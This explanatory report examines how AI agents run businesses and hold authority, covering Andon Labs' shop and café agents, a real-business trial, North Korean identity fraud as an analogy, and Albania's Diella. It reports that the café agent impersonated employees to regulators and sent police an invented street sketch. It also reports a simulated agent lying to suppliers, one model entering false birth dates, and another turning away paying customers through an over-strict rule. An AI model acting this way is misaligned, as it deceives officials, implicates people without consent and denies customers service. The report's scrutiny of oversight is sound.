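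Mona's dealings with officials were worse. Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time* reports that it applied to the police for outdoor seating with an invented sketch of a street it had never seen. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* adds that it impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. An official reading those emails would have held the employees to statements the AI had written, though unlike nominees, they had not agreed to lend their names.

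### Who signed and who decided

| Act | Project Vend | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | None, the first shop stood in Anthropic's office | The founders signed and decided | Andon Labs signed and decided |
| Ordering stock | Humans bought, Claudius mostly chose | The company pays, Luna chooses | The company pays, Mona chooses |
| Employing staff | Nobody, since Claudius had no authority to hire | Andon Labs is the employer, Luna chose whom to hire | The company is the employer, Mona ran the hiring |
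| Permits | Not reported | Not reported | The company answers for them, Mona applied |
| Tax | The companies owe it; who files is not reported | The same | The same |

For the café, the company is probably Vectorview AB. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* reports that the café's website lists Vectorview AB as the operator, and Andon Labs used to call itself Vectorview.

The agents made many of the everyday decisions, but a company was responsible for every obligation. The manager of a chain store similarly orders goods that somebody else must pay for. A candle wholesaler can sue the company if it isn't paid, so it has little reason to ask who picked the candles. Governments have rules about who may award a contract, but a private firm can leave the choice to any person or AI system.

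Private purchasing is therefore a very weak check on an agent. The landlord had more reason to be careful, since three years of rent is a large debt, and the founders signed the lease themselves.

### Paying a stranger for one task

An agent can direct people without employing anyone by using a company's account on a website where people sell their work. The agent posts a task and a price, someone accepts, and the company pays by card when the work is done. The worker's contract is with the company or the marketplace, so the agent doesn't need the legal standing to make one. The worker may not know that software wrote the instructions.

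Luna has already used people this way. A muralist it commissioned painted a mural for the shop, though the moon face doesn't match the ones on the merchandise. Luna also tried to hire a painter through the review site Yelp, but picked one in Afghanistan.

RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, is meant to let AI agents hire people. People list their skills, location and hourly rate, and an agent can search the listings and book someone through a software connection, or post a task for people to apply to. Tens of thousands of people signed up within days, but sign-ups don't measure how many were hired. When Wired reporter Reece Rogers offered his services there that month, he earned nothing, and the tasks he found were largely publicity for AI start-ups. This early evidence suggests that the site had far more people looking for work than agents offering it.

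General marketplaces probably matter more than those built for AI agents. They already have the workers, and an agent using a company's account looks like any other customer. The same is true of job sites, where Luna found its staff without any special service for agents.

### Stopping the agent, or refusing it

Andon Labs can switch Luna off at any time. The company also holds the lease, employs the staff and can cancel the card, so Luna has power over the shop only as long as the company allows. Anthropic had the same right over Claudius and used it after an employee convinced Claudius that a vote on what to name the CEO agent had elected a human colleague as CEO. The people running the trial had to take back control.

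The right to switch off an agent becomes harder to use as a business comes to depend on it. In June two members of a digital psychiatry team tried to buy mugs at Andon Market while Luna was offline. The clerk could not take cash or a card because nobody had authorised it. The two customers spent about two weeks emailing Luna, and the mugs arrived broken. Switching Luna off for good would leave Andon Labs with the rent, the wages and a shop that had dealt with its suppliers through the agent's inbox. Andon Labs can absorb that because the shop is a small experiment, but a company with 200 shops might hesitate to switch its agent off.

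Other owners may also watch less closely. In September Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform it uses to run these businesses, so that anyone could hand a company to agents. Andon Labs itself aims to remove routine human approval. Y Combinator's profile of the start-up, *Andon Labs*, includes the line "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage."

Workers at Andon Market can refuse Luna's requests, and sometimes do. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he sometimes ignores requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also keeps asking him to remove an electrical cover built into the floor, which it mistakes for a loose coaster. He said he felt almost as if he ran the store himself, with an AI keeping a checklist. He called Luna a decent manager, but Ynetnews reports that other workers found the experience "nauseating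 and disgusting".

He risks little by refusing a task because Andon Labs guarantees his pay. A worker would risk more in a firm where the agent controlled the rota and nobody reviewed its decisions. Refusals also do little to restrict an agent that can ask strangers. If only one person in 20 would accept an odd task, and each decides independently, an agent that asks 100 people has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one who accepts. Most tasks would not look odd anyway, because a person who hangs a sign or collects a parcel sees only a small part of what the agent is doing.

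Employment law places duties on an employer that can pay wages and answer a claim. American federal wage law counts people as employed if a business "suffers or permits" them to work, so a company whose agent hires someone would probably owe wages even if no human approved the hire. If the Anthropic employee had accepted the security guard job and worked the hours, a court would have asked which company benefited and disregarded the $10 rate.

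The two countries differ more on dismissal. A California employer can generally dismiss someone without giving a reason, so Luna's recommendation needed little legal justification. Swedish law requires objective grounds for dismissing a permanent employee, and someone at the company would have to defend those grounds.

These rules protect the worker, but they don't require a human to make the decision. They work well when a solvent company backs the agent, as Andon Labs does. If the employer were one of Bayern's ownerless LLCs, a worker could win a lawsuit against it and still be unable to collect any money. The law also gives less protection to independent contractors hired for single tasks, which is how an agent without a sponsor would most likely hire people.

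### Whether better models remove the errors

So far the agents' own mistakes have limited them at least as much as any law. Luna lost its staff rota the day after its shop opened, and an agent that makes errors like that is unlikely to build a lasting business. Newer models have since overtaken the ones Claudius and Luna ran on, though, so later agents may make fewer mistakes.

Simulations support the reply. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a simulated vending business for a year. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, compared with $10,937 for the older Claude Opus 4.7. However, simulated customers are easier to please than real ones, and the simulation doesn't include phone calls to the shop.

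AI agents did much worse in the newest real trial. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs had three current models each start five online businesses, and gave every business $1,000, a US bank account and a debit card. All 15 had lost money when the trial ended 77 hours later. The losses below come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, and the last column comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*.

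| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Behaviour on sign-up forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | Refused to accept terms of service for the business |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | Refused to enter a false birth date |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | Twice entered a made-up birth date |

GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it spent little. It turned away paying customers because it applied a rule about delivery within 24 hours too strictly. Fable sold funeral programmes and energy reports for builders, but spent more on advertising than it earned. One of its businesses, Translated by Tomorrow, made a single sale and lost $104.

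The trial lasted only three days, and many human founders would also have lost money by then. Fable turned 1.7% of its advertising clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Better models could plausibly close that gap. Models also fall short of people in broader tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

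Commercial errors are a poor long-term safeguard. Within a year, Claudius went from losing money to mostly avoiding losses, helped by better models, tools and procedures. Better business results also do not guarantee better conduct. The Associated Press report describes an agent that, in a vending simulation, promised refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices.

Sign-up forms that ask for a birth date are a different kind of obstacle, because making a model more capable doesn't give it one. Astra asked humans for help 21 times, while Neon completed tasks that the other models had passed to a person. If a website accepts any date, the form stops only agents that are unwilling to lie.

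## North Korean remote workers as a test of borrowed identities

Andon Labs openly takes responsibility for everything its agents do. An agent without such a sponsor would have to use someone else's identity, and the best evidence on how well that works comes from people who have done it. Thousands of North Korean IT workers take remote jobs at Western companies while posing as someone else. Since 2025, American courts have sentenced a series of people who helped them. The case records show how an employer can check one person's identity while another person does the job and a third collects the pay.

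### Christina Chapman's house

Christina Chapman, of Litchfield Park, Arizona, helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 American companies and two international ones. The workers used identities they had stolen from 68 Americans. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) puts the proceeds at more than $17 million and lists a television network, a carmaker and an aerospace manufacturer among the employers.

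Chapman received the laptops that companies sent to their new employees. She kept many of them running at home so the work appeared to come from inside the United States, and shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. Wages went into her bank accounts, and she sent money to people overseas. The scheme lasted about three years, until federal agents searched her house in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops. She had labelled each one with its associated company and identity.

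She pleaded guilty in February 2025 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money. In July a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison and ordered her to forfeit about $284,000 that was to be paid to the North Koreans. He also ordered her to pay $176,850, which is what she had charged them for her help, according to Fortune (2025).

According to an earlier Fortune (2025) article, prosecutors wrote that the scheme had also created false tax debts in the names of the 68 Americans, and that one of them could not get unemployment benefits because a worker was using the same Social Security number.

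### What each institution saw

| Link in the chain | Who could have noticed | What they saw | What they missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen or lent identity | The employer's hiring staff | Details of a real American | The applicant was someone else |
| A person in the country who receives the equipment | The employer's IT staff | A laptop at an American address | Its user was abroad |
| An employer that never meets the worker | The worker's manager | Finished work | Who had done it |
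| A payroll account | The bank | A real customer receiving wages | Who would end up with the money |
| Tax records | The IRS and the Social Security Administration | Wages reported for real people | Those people had not earned them |

Most of these institutions had some correct information. Heith Janke, who led the FBI's Phoenix office, told FOX 10 Phoenix that the companies' logs showed connections from inside the United States, as the companies expected. Chapman's bank could have correctly identified her as Christina Chapman, which was her real name.

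The workers used each of the 68 identities at an average of between four and five employers, but each employer could see only one of those jobs. Among the institutions in the table, only the tax and Social Security agencies had records of all of them. Even in those records, four or five employers in three years would not look odd for a contract programmer.

The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement what first led agents to Chapman. Matthew Knoot, who hosted laptops in Nashville, also stopped when the FBI searched his home in August 2023. The department does not credit an employer's or a bank's identity check in either case.

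### What helpers earn and what they risk

The schemes paid their helpers little. The table's figures come from the announcement of Chapman's sentence and from the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, which covers Knoot and a New Yorker, Erick Prince. The percentages are calculated from those figures.

| Helper | Employers | Money the scheme earned | Helper's pay | Helper's share | Prison term |
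|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 311 | Over $17 million | $176,850 | 1% | 102 months |
| Prince | Over 64 | Over $943,000 | $89,000 | 9% | 18 months |
| Knoot | At least 4 | Over $250,000 | $15,100 | 6% | 18 months |

Prince had accomplices who may also have taken a share, so help could have cost more than 9% in his case. Chapman earned about $59,000 a year, or roughly $570 for each employer, and was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison.

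Prince also used his own company, Taggcar Inc., to supply "certified" IT workers to American firms. A bank's ownership check on Taggcar would have led to Prince, a real American, not to the workers overseas.

The employers in Knoot's case also spent over $500,000 auditing and repairing their systems, about twice what they had paid the worker, who was using the name of a real man, "Andrew M." The court ordered Knoot to repay them $15,100.

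Other prison sentences fall in the same range. Kejia Wang, of New Jersey, got 108 months for a scheme that used at least 80 stolen identities at more than 100 companies and earned over $5 million, according to the Justice Department. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen identities to the workers, got 60 months (Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*). By May 2026, the department had counted eight sentences in five months for Americans who hosted laptops.

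The raids have continued. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced actions in 16 states, including the seizure of about 200 computers and 29 financial accounts. In October 2026 it announced charges against 14 people, two arrests, and searches in Texas at more than 40 suspected "laptop farms," the investigators' term for homes like Chapman's (Justice Department, 2026). The indictment describes a scheme that ran from 2019 to 2026 and earned more than $3 million from about 70 companies (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*).

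The Chapman, Wang, Knoot, Prince and 2026 schemes together earned about $26 million over several years. CBS News reports an official estimate that North Korea's IT workers brought in nearly $800 million in 2024 alone. Even if that estimate is double the true figure, most of the money came from jobs outside these prosecutions.

### Ignorance as a defence

Chapman said she had not known that a sanctioned country was involved. She was still liable for fraud, because fraud depends on knowing that the employer is being deceived, and a helper can know that without knowing who is behind the deception. The same would presumably apply to a helper who fronted for an AI agent believing it was a person.

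Someone who lends their own name is in a somewhat better position than Chapman, because aggravated identity theft, which adds a mandatory two years in prison, covers using another person's identity without lawful authority. The lender can still be guilty of fraud. The Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that a person who wins a contract through an important lie can be guilty of fraud without intending the other side to lose money, so good work for the employer may be no defence. Greig reports that a court has convicted and sentenced an active-duty American soldier for letting the workers use his identity.

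A helper who believes the arrangement is legitimate may not have committed fraud. The FBI says the North Korean workers rely on Americans, some of whom know about the scheme and some of whom don't, and look for people under financial stress. Such people probably don't follow the Justice Department's announcements.

The threat of prison also reaches only some of the people involved. Two North Koreans charged alongside Prince are still fugitives. In each of these cases, prosecutors found someone to hold accountable, but that person was not in charge.

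### What the workers use AI for

Anthropic and OpenAI have both found suspected North Korean workers among their users. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a large group of accounts that used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, tailor applications, prepare for interviews and then do the job. The report attributes 61% of the activity to building the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% to other programming, 10% to interview preparation and 3% to work on servers. About 80% of the use appeared to come from people who already had a job.

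Anthropic concluded that these workers depended completely on AI. They seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without Claude, and some asked it to explain an emoticon or a colleague's remark about a picnic. North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send abroad. Anthropic believes that AI models have removed that limit.

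That may go too far, because Anthropic could see only what people brought to Claude, and people tend to bring the things they find hard. A more skilled worker would have left less evidence. In July 2026, eleven governments still described the workers as often highly skilled in *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre. There is good evidence for the smaller claim that some people who could not have held these jobs alone were holding them with a model's help.

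OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) makes more cautious claims, reporting that the company could not determine where its suspects were or whether they succeeded. OpenAI found what looked like two groups, a core that ran the operation and contractors who filled in applications. The core group also used ChatGPT to write text about recruiting people in the United States to receive laptops. This recruiting is the part of the scheme an AI agent would most need to manage.

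Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) discusses the same workers as an example of AI multiplying what people can do, while human operators still choose objectives and targets. Later models are better programmers than those of 2025, so people probably do less of the daily work now. But the workers were still paying for human labour in October 2026. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) reports that they increasingly pass their assignments to freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria, whom they pay a fraction of the salary.

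Both AI companies banned the accounts, and OpenAI points out that it could see every step of the operation because each one used its models. Anthropic, however, found the accounts it banned by starting from other people's public reports. A banned user can also switch to an open-weight model, where no company monitors the conversation.

### Checks that employers and banks have added

Amazon has published more about its defences than most employers have. Its security chief, Stephen Schmidt, said the company had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024, and that attempts had risen by 27% a quarter during 2025 (Tom's Hardware's *Over 1,800 North Korean applicants flood Amazon*). Amazon uses an AI model to screen applications for anomalies, has staff verify what it finds, and checks backgrounds and credentials.

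The 1,800 cases show that screening catches some people, but the share it catches is unknown because nobody knows how many got through. It is also unclear how many of the 1,800 were really North Korean. Part of the 27% increase could come from Amazon getting better at spotting them.

Fortune (2025) reports that Amazon now holds more interviews in person, and that Schmidt sees a security benefit in making staff return to the office. Office work is a much harder check for a paid stand-in to pass. An in-person interview shows only that a real person can answer the questions on one day, while office work requires the same person to do the job in front of colleagues for as long as it lasts.

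The eleven governments also recommend in-person interviews, but warn in the same alert that the workers' stand-ins have begun to meet clients face to face. The FBI says Americans are now taking money to appear on camera, attend interviews, complete drug tests and give fingerprints. A fingerprint check would then correctly identify a real person who was never going to do the work.

Some evidence suggests that stricter hiring helps. The workers tried and failed to get jobs at two federal agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Federal Protective Service, according to WYSU (2025). Federal agencies generally take fingerprints and inspect documents in person before issuing a staff pass. But two agencies is a tiny sample, and it is unclear from the reports which check stopped the applicants.

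The workers' own behaviour is better evidence. The FBI says they are hiring more helpers because companies have become better at detecting them, and that they now spread their laptops over more homes so that one raid does less damage. The seizures fit this, as agents took more than 90 laptops from Chapman's house in 2023, but about seven computers per site in the 2025 raids and fewer than five devices per home in Texas. So the checks have made the scheme more expensive and harder to run, but have not stopped it. Researchers quoted in iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* expect the disruption from the Texas raids to be short-lived.

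The FBI recommends that employers practice what it calls "identity in depth", which means repeating checks throughout a person's employment and considering several weak signs together. It says that passports, live verification and E-Verify, the government's system for confirming that someone may work in the United States, make things harder for the North Korean workers, but that no single sign is reliable. It also warns that aggressive screening carries an unusually high risk of rejecting honest applicants. Blocking names linked to the scheme can hurt the people whose identities the workers stole.

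The public record contains less about banks. The FBI notes that the workers go through bank accounts unusually fast, partly because providers keep closing them, which suggests that closures delay the workers but that replacements are easy to find. In their alert, the governments tell job platforms to look for accounts held under a different name from the worker's. That comparison applies directly to a case like Chapman's, where one woman received many people's wages, but it would miss a nominee who lends both a name and a bank account. In October 2026 the US Treasury targeted a later stage in the movement of the money by sanctioning two Russians it accuses of laundering about $3.5 million each for the scheme (Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*).

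### What carries over to software

Name checks that fail to catch North Korean remote workers would fail to catch AI agents in almost the same way. When a North Korean worker subcontracts an assignment, the employee on the payroll, the person who attended the interview and the freelancer writing the code may be three different people, while a team leader in another location takes the money. The employer would see no difference if an AI agent replaced the freelancer, and probably wouldn't notice if one replaced the team leader.

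Recruitment is harder to judge. Much of it happens online, through advertisements for small freelance jobs and made-up stories about why the employer needs help. Models can write such material, and Luna has hired shop staff openly after short phone calls. None of the steps looks clearly beyond a current agent. But people ran the operation in all these cases, and some current models would be poor at it because they refuse to deceive. In Andon Labs' latest trial, Claude Fable 5.2 refused even to enter a false birth date.

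The workers also have the support of a government, which takes an estimated 85 to 90% of their earnings. It trained many of them and can sustain years of failed applications and lost laptops. The FBI knows of no other country that has put state resources into employment fraud like this. If ordinary criminal gangs, which have human intelligence but no state support, have not built anything comparable, an AI agent acting alone would probably not find it easy.

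An AI agent would find the bargain especially difficult to enforce. Chapman received the wages first and could have kept them, and the organiser of a fraud cannot sue to recover the proceeds. The FBI reports that North Korea's workers have threatened violence to get paid and have hired people to make the threats in person. An AI agent could stop paying a helper who cheated it, or look for another one, but it would have no control over the money until the helper sent it on.

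## Albania's AI minister and the award of public contracts

A government can openly give an AI system a role, so the system doesn't need a stolen identity or a paid helper. On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new cabinet. He said it would make all decisions on public tenders, the competitions in which firms bid for government contracts, and that the tenders would be "100-percent corruption-free" (Dawn, 2025). By late November 2026, there was no public evidence that Diella had decided any tenders.

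### A minister missing from the list

Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The state's information technology agency, AKSHI, built it with Microsoft. AKSHI reports directly to Prime Minister Edi Rama, according to the Swiss journalist Nicole Anliker.

On 12 September President Bajram Begaj signed a decree appointing Rama prime minister. Its second article gave Rama "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence", according to Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. Three days later Begaj appointed 16 ministers, and Diella was not among them. The president's office described the decree's second article as giving the prime minister a specific function, according to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’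 Be Carried Out?* When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement broke the constitution, he did not call Diella's role a ministerial post, the Denver Gazette reports.

So the decree gave Rama a duty without giving Diella an office. A BBC report carried in GhanaWeb's *Albania appoints first-ever AI minister; here's what it seeks to tackle* (2025) called the appointment symbolic because the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens. That requirement keeps an AI from being a minister even without a ban on AI personhood. In DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the legal expert Sokol Hazizaj raised the more practical objection that Albanian law doesn't define who is accountable for what an AI system does in government.

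On 18 September Rama showed parliament a video in which Diella said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The cabinet's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament, according to Fortune (2025), but approving the programme did not make Diella a minister.

A lawsuit helps show who answers for Diella. The actor Anila Bisha is seeking €1 million in damages, saying the government used her face and voice for the avatar without permission. According to DW, the defendants are the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, a private company and Rama. The government denies misusing her likeness. Diella is not a defendant because it is not a legal person and has no money.

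### What Diella does

Rama soon described a much smaller role for Diella. "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" he said, according to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*. In October 2025 the IT specialist Besmir Semanaj told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot". The government had published nothing about its training data, its code or the people supervising it.

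Reported dates for using AI in tenders have also varied. In September 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, was aiming for autumn 2027, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* by the Media and Information Agency, the government press office. About three weeks later, she promised a start "within the autumn", according to the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. Autumn 2027 looks more realistic, because Rama said on 17 November that the government was only then ready to begin building the new electronic purchasing system.

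In a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said Diella would keep a virtual file on every business, using data from more than 40 public registers, so that bidders no longer had to collect certificates. Diella's "supervision" would cover writing technical specifications, calculating budget ceilings, and examining and evaluating bids. He also promised a second avatar, Gjoni. But he said humans would still make the decisions and losing bidders would be able to check each step by hand, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni*.

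"Supervision" could mean that the software points out mistakes in scores that officials have written, or that it writes the scores and an official approves them. Rama's promise that humans will decide is compatible with either.

### The investigation of AKSHI

On 16 December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced an investigation into rigged tenders at AKSHI. Two senior officials were placed under house arrest, according to the Tirana Times.

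IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports charges against AKSHI's director, her deputy and two owners of technology companies. Prosecutors accuse the officials of steering contracts to a criminal group in exchange for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. A court has ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money. As of August 2026, no one had been indicted and the investigation was continuing. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted that the case was still affecting Diella on the anniversary of its appointment.

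Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and nobody has produced evidence that anyone tampered with the software. The charges are relevant because an algorithm can be trusted only if the people who build and instruct it are honest. Alfapress, summarising a New York Times report, raises the possibility that someone could program such a system to ignore certain evidence of corruption. In the same report, the legal scholar Andi Hoxhaj responded that the government had not interfered in the investigation, which he took as a good sign.

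### A tender from specification to payment

Rama's plan would involve Diella at nearly every stage of a tender, and the stages differ in how much they settle.

A tender starts with a specification, which states what the government wants and what experience a firm needs to qualify. Officials publish it, receive bids and exclude firms that don't qualify. They then score the remaining bids, award the contract to the winner and sign it. The government pays as the work is delivered. Losing bidders can appeal, usually before the contract is signed, and firms can often challenge the specification before anyone has bid.

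| Step | Software advises if | Software decides in effect if |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | Officials rewrite its draft | Nobody in the office knows enough to change the draft |
| Checking bidders | It lists missing documents | It excludes a firm whose bid no official then reads |
| Scoring bids | It points out inconsistent scores | Officials copy its scores |
| Awarding | It ranks the bids for a committee to discuss | The rules give the contract to whoever it ranks first |
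| Signing | It prepares the contract | The officer signs whatever arrives |
| Paying | It compares the invoice with the delivery record | A match releases the money |
| Hearing appeals | It finds similar past cases | The appeals body asks the same system whether the score was right |

A tender's specification can determine the winner before anyone bids. If it required five years' experience of running election archives, for example, and only one firm in the country had it, that firm would win even if every later step were honest. In September 2026 Albania's procurement appeals body let the Central Election Commission go ahead with a tender worth 34.3 million lek (about €340,000) for an archive of election results. Gazeta Telegraf's *KPP "shpëton" tenderin 340 mijë euro të Celibashit* alleges that the criteria were tailored, comparing them to a made-to-measure suit.

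Scoring can be just as decisive. Suppose two firms bid for a contract. Firm A asks €1 million and gets 70 points out of 100 for quality. Firm B asks €1.2 million and gets 90. Firm A gets 100 points for price because its bid is the cheapest, and Firm B gets 100 × 1/1.2, or 83.3.

| Weight of price and quality | Firm A | Firm B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 85.0 | 86.7 | B |
| 60% and 40% | 88.0 | 86.0 | A |
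| 50% and 50%, with B's quality marked 86 | 85.0 | 84.7 | A |

Moving ten percentage points of weight from quality to price changes the winner, and so does taking four points off B's quality score. Neither change would look suspicious in a file. The person who signs the contract can refuse to sign, but generally can't award it to the other firm, because under the published rules the highest score wins. An AI system that wrote the weights and marked the bids would therefore have most of the power over who gets the money, even if a human signed every contract.

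### The American warrant

The United States is unusually strict about who can sign a government contract. Only a contracting officer can sign a federal contract, and only within the limits stated on a written certificate called a warrant. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, sets this requirement. An overhaul that began in 2025 cut much of the regulation but kept the warrant.

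The Supreme Court held in *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947) that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official lacks authority. A supplier who accepts an order from the wrong employee may never get paid, unless someone with authority later approves it. The rule for private companies is less strict, so a supplier to the US Army has more reason to ask for a warrant than Andon Market's wholesaler has to ask who chose the goods.

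Small purchases are an exception. Since October 2025, an employee with a government purchase card has generally needed only a simpler written delegation to buy goods worth up to $15,000. An AI agent with the card number would be in much the same position as an agent with a company card.

In the United States, a 2011 policy letter from the White House's procurement office also reserves some functions for federal employees, including deciding what to buy, approving specifications and evaluation criteria, voting on the panel that selects a supplier, finding that a price is reasonable, and awarding and terminating the contract. The list is sensible because it covers the early steps as well as the signing of the contract. Contractors may still help draft a specification or evaluate a technical proposal, provided officials watch them more closely than usual.

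The letter was a response to concerns about contractors, so it does not specify how much of this work software may do, but one of its tests is easy to apply to software. A contractor has gone too far if its work is so extensive, or so close to a finished decision, that it effectively pre-empts the official's judgment. A scoring system whose marks go straight into the award notice would fail that test.

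### When the officer approves everything

The warrant is useful even if a contracting officer approves whatever an AI system recommends. Suppliers can check that the officer had authority, and the warrant limits the size of each contract the officer can sign. Investigators have a person to question, and the agency can cancel the warrant with a letter.

However, the warrant doesn't make the officer understand the recommendation. An officer who never disagrees with it resembles a nominee, even though the government chose the officer and nobody has lied. Investigators might learn only that the officer trusted the score.

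In some cases, officials rarely overrule software even when they can. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Clerks left results unchanged partly because they lacked time and feared having to justify a change to a supervisor.

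A low rate could also mean that the program was usually right. But if it was wrong in 5% of cases, the clerks would have fixed at most 12% of the errors (0.58 divided by 5), even if every change they made was a correction.

Reviewers can do better. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault made some risk scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they could not see the fault. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form their own view.

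An officer who reads only the system's summary of the bids has no such independent view. It would help if the agency had the officer score a random sample of bids before seeing the system's marks, and if it occasionally inserted a recommendation it knew was bad. If the officer approves the bad recommendation, the review is not working. Both checks would take up time that the agency bought the software to save.

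### Less bribery, or bribery in a different place

Rama has a reasonable case for automation. An official who scores bids can take bribes or favour relatives, while software has no personal interests to serve. It can apply the same criteria to every bid. It can also record every document it read and every mark it gave, which human committees often fail to do. Small firms would gain if they no longer had to spend days collecting certificates that the state already holds.

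He also quotes figures to show that Albanian purchasing is cleaner than its reputation. Contracts negotiated directly, without a competition, fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. In 2025, 23% of competitions attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. These figures partly weaken the case for Diella, since the improvement happened without it. They also don't measure how often several firms bid but the specification suited only one, or how often someone frightened a rival away.

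The argument against automation is that it gives control to whoever builds and instructs the system. If one person can set the weights for every tender, a corrupt official no longer has to bribe a committee for each one. Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, warns that interference with the code or the training data could favour chosen bidders without leaving a trace. He has no evidence that anyone in Albania plans this, but AKSHI would be a tempting place to try it, and prosecutors already suspect its former managers of doing something similar by hand. Bidders also pose a risk because they write the documents that the system reads and have a strong incentive to find out what it scores highly.

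Scoring by a model also makes appeals harder. A losing bidder normally challenges the reasons for a score, for example by arguing that the committee overlooked a certificate or marked two identical answers differently. If the only reason is that the model gave the bid 71, the bidder has nothing to challenge. The appeals body can run the model again, but getting the same score again shows only that the model is consistent.

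Appeals matter to people who want to rig tenders. IntelliNews reports that prosecutors suspect a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. In the United States, bidders won some relief in roughly half the protests they brought to the Government Accountability Office in fiscal year 2024, often because the contracting agency reconsidered before a ruling.

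Rama's promise of a process that people can follow by hand would answer much of this objection if the system explained each mark in terms that a person could check against the bid. The state would also have to keep the exact version of the model, its instructions and all its other inputs. Without these, even a complete log would not explain why one firm won. IntelliNews noted in August that the government had not yet explained in detail how Diella would oversee tenders.

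### Taking authority back from a state's system

A bank can close a suspicious account without anyone's permission, but only someone with the legal power to do so can withdraw authority that a state has given an AI system. That person may be the one who benefits from the system's authority.

Albania has recently had trouble suspending a human minister. A special anti-corruption court ordered the suspension of Belinda Balluku, the deputy prime minister, during a criminal investigation. Rama took the dispute to the Constitutional Court in November 2025. On 12 December the court put her back in office until it could hold a full hearing, according to Telegrafi's *The Constitutional Court reinstates Belinda Balluku*. The court held the hearing on 22 January, and its *Decision no. 8* (2026) is dated 6 February, 11 weeks after Rama's application. The result left the suspension in force but did not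 settle whether a court may suspend a serving minister, according to Tirana Times' *Deputy Prime Minister Resuspended By Court Ruling* (2026).

Diella would be much easier to remove today. It holds no office, so Rama could have AKSHI switch it off without a court hearing. But the decree makes Rama responsible for the system, and he has staked some of his reputation on it. A court or an opposition party that wanted to remove it would probably have to fight him, as the anti-corruption court did over Balluku.

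The system would be harder to remove if parliament wrote it into procurement law. Officials would then have to use it, and the treasury would have to pay on the contracts it helped to award. Ministries would also lose the staff who knew how to write a specification or score a bid without it. An Albanian road builder who distrusts the system cannot switch to a competitor, as a bank's customer can, because only the Albanian state awards its public contracts.

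Withdrawing authority also leaves earlier decisions in place. Under the American regulation, contracts that an officer signed before losing their warrant still bind the government. The rule protects suppliers who acted in good faith. Suppose Albania discovered in 2029 that its system had favoured one group of firms for two years. It could turn the system off the same day, but it would still have hundreds of signed contracts and half-built roads, and a court might have to decide for each contract whether the firm could keep the money.
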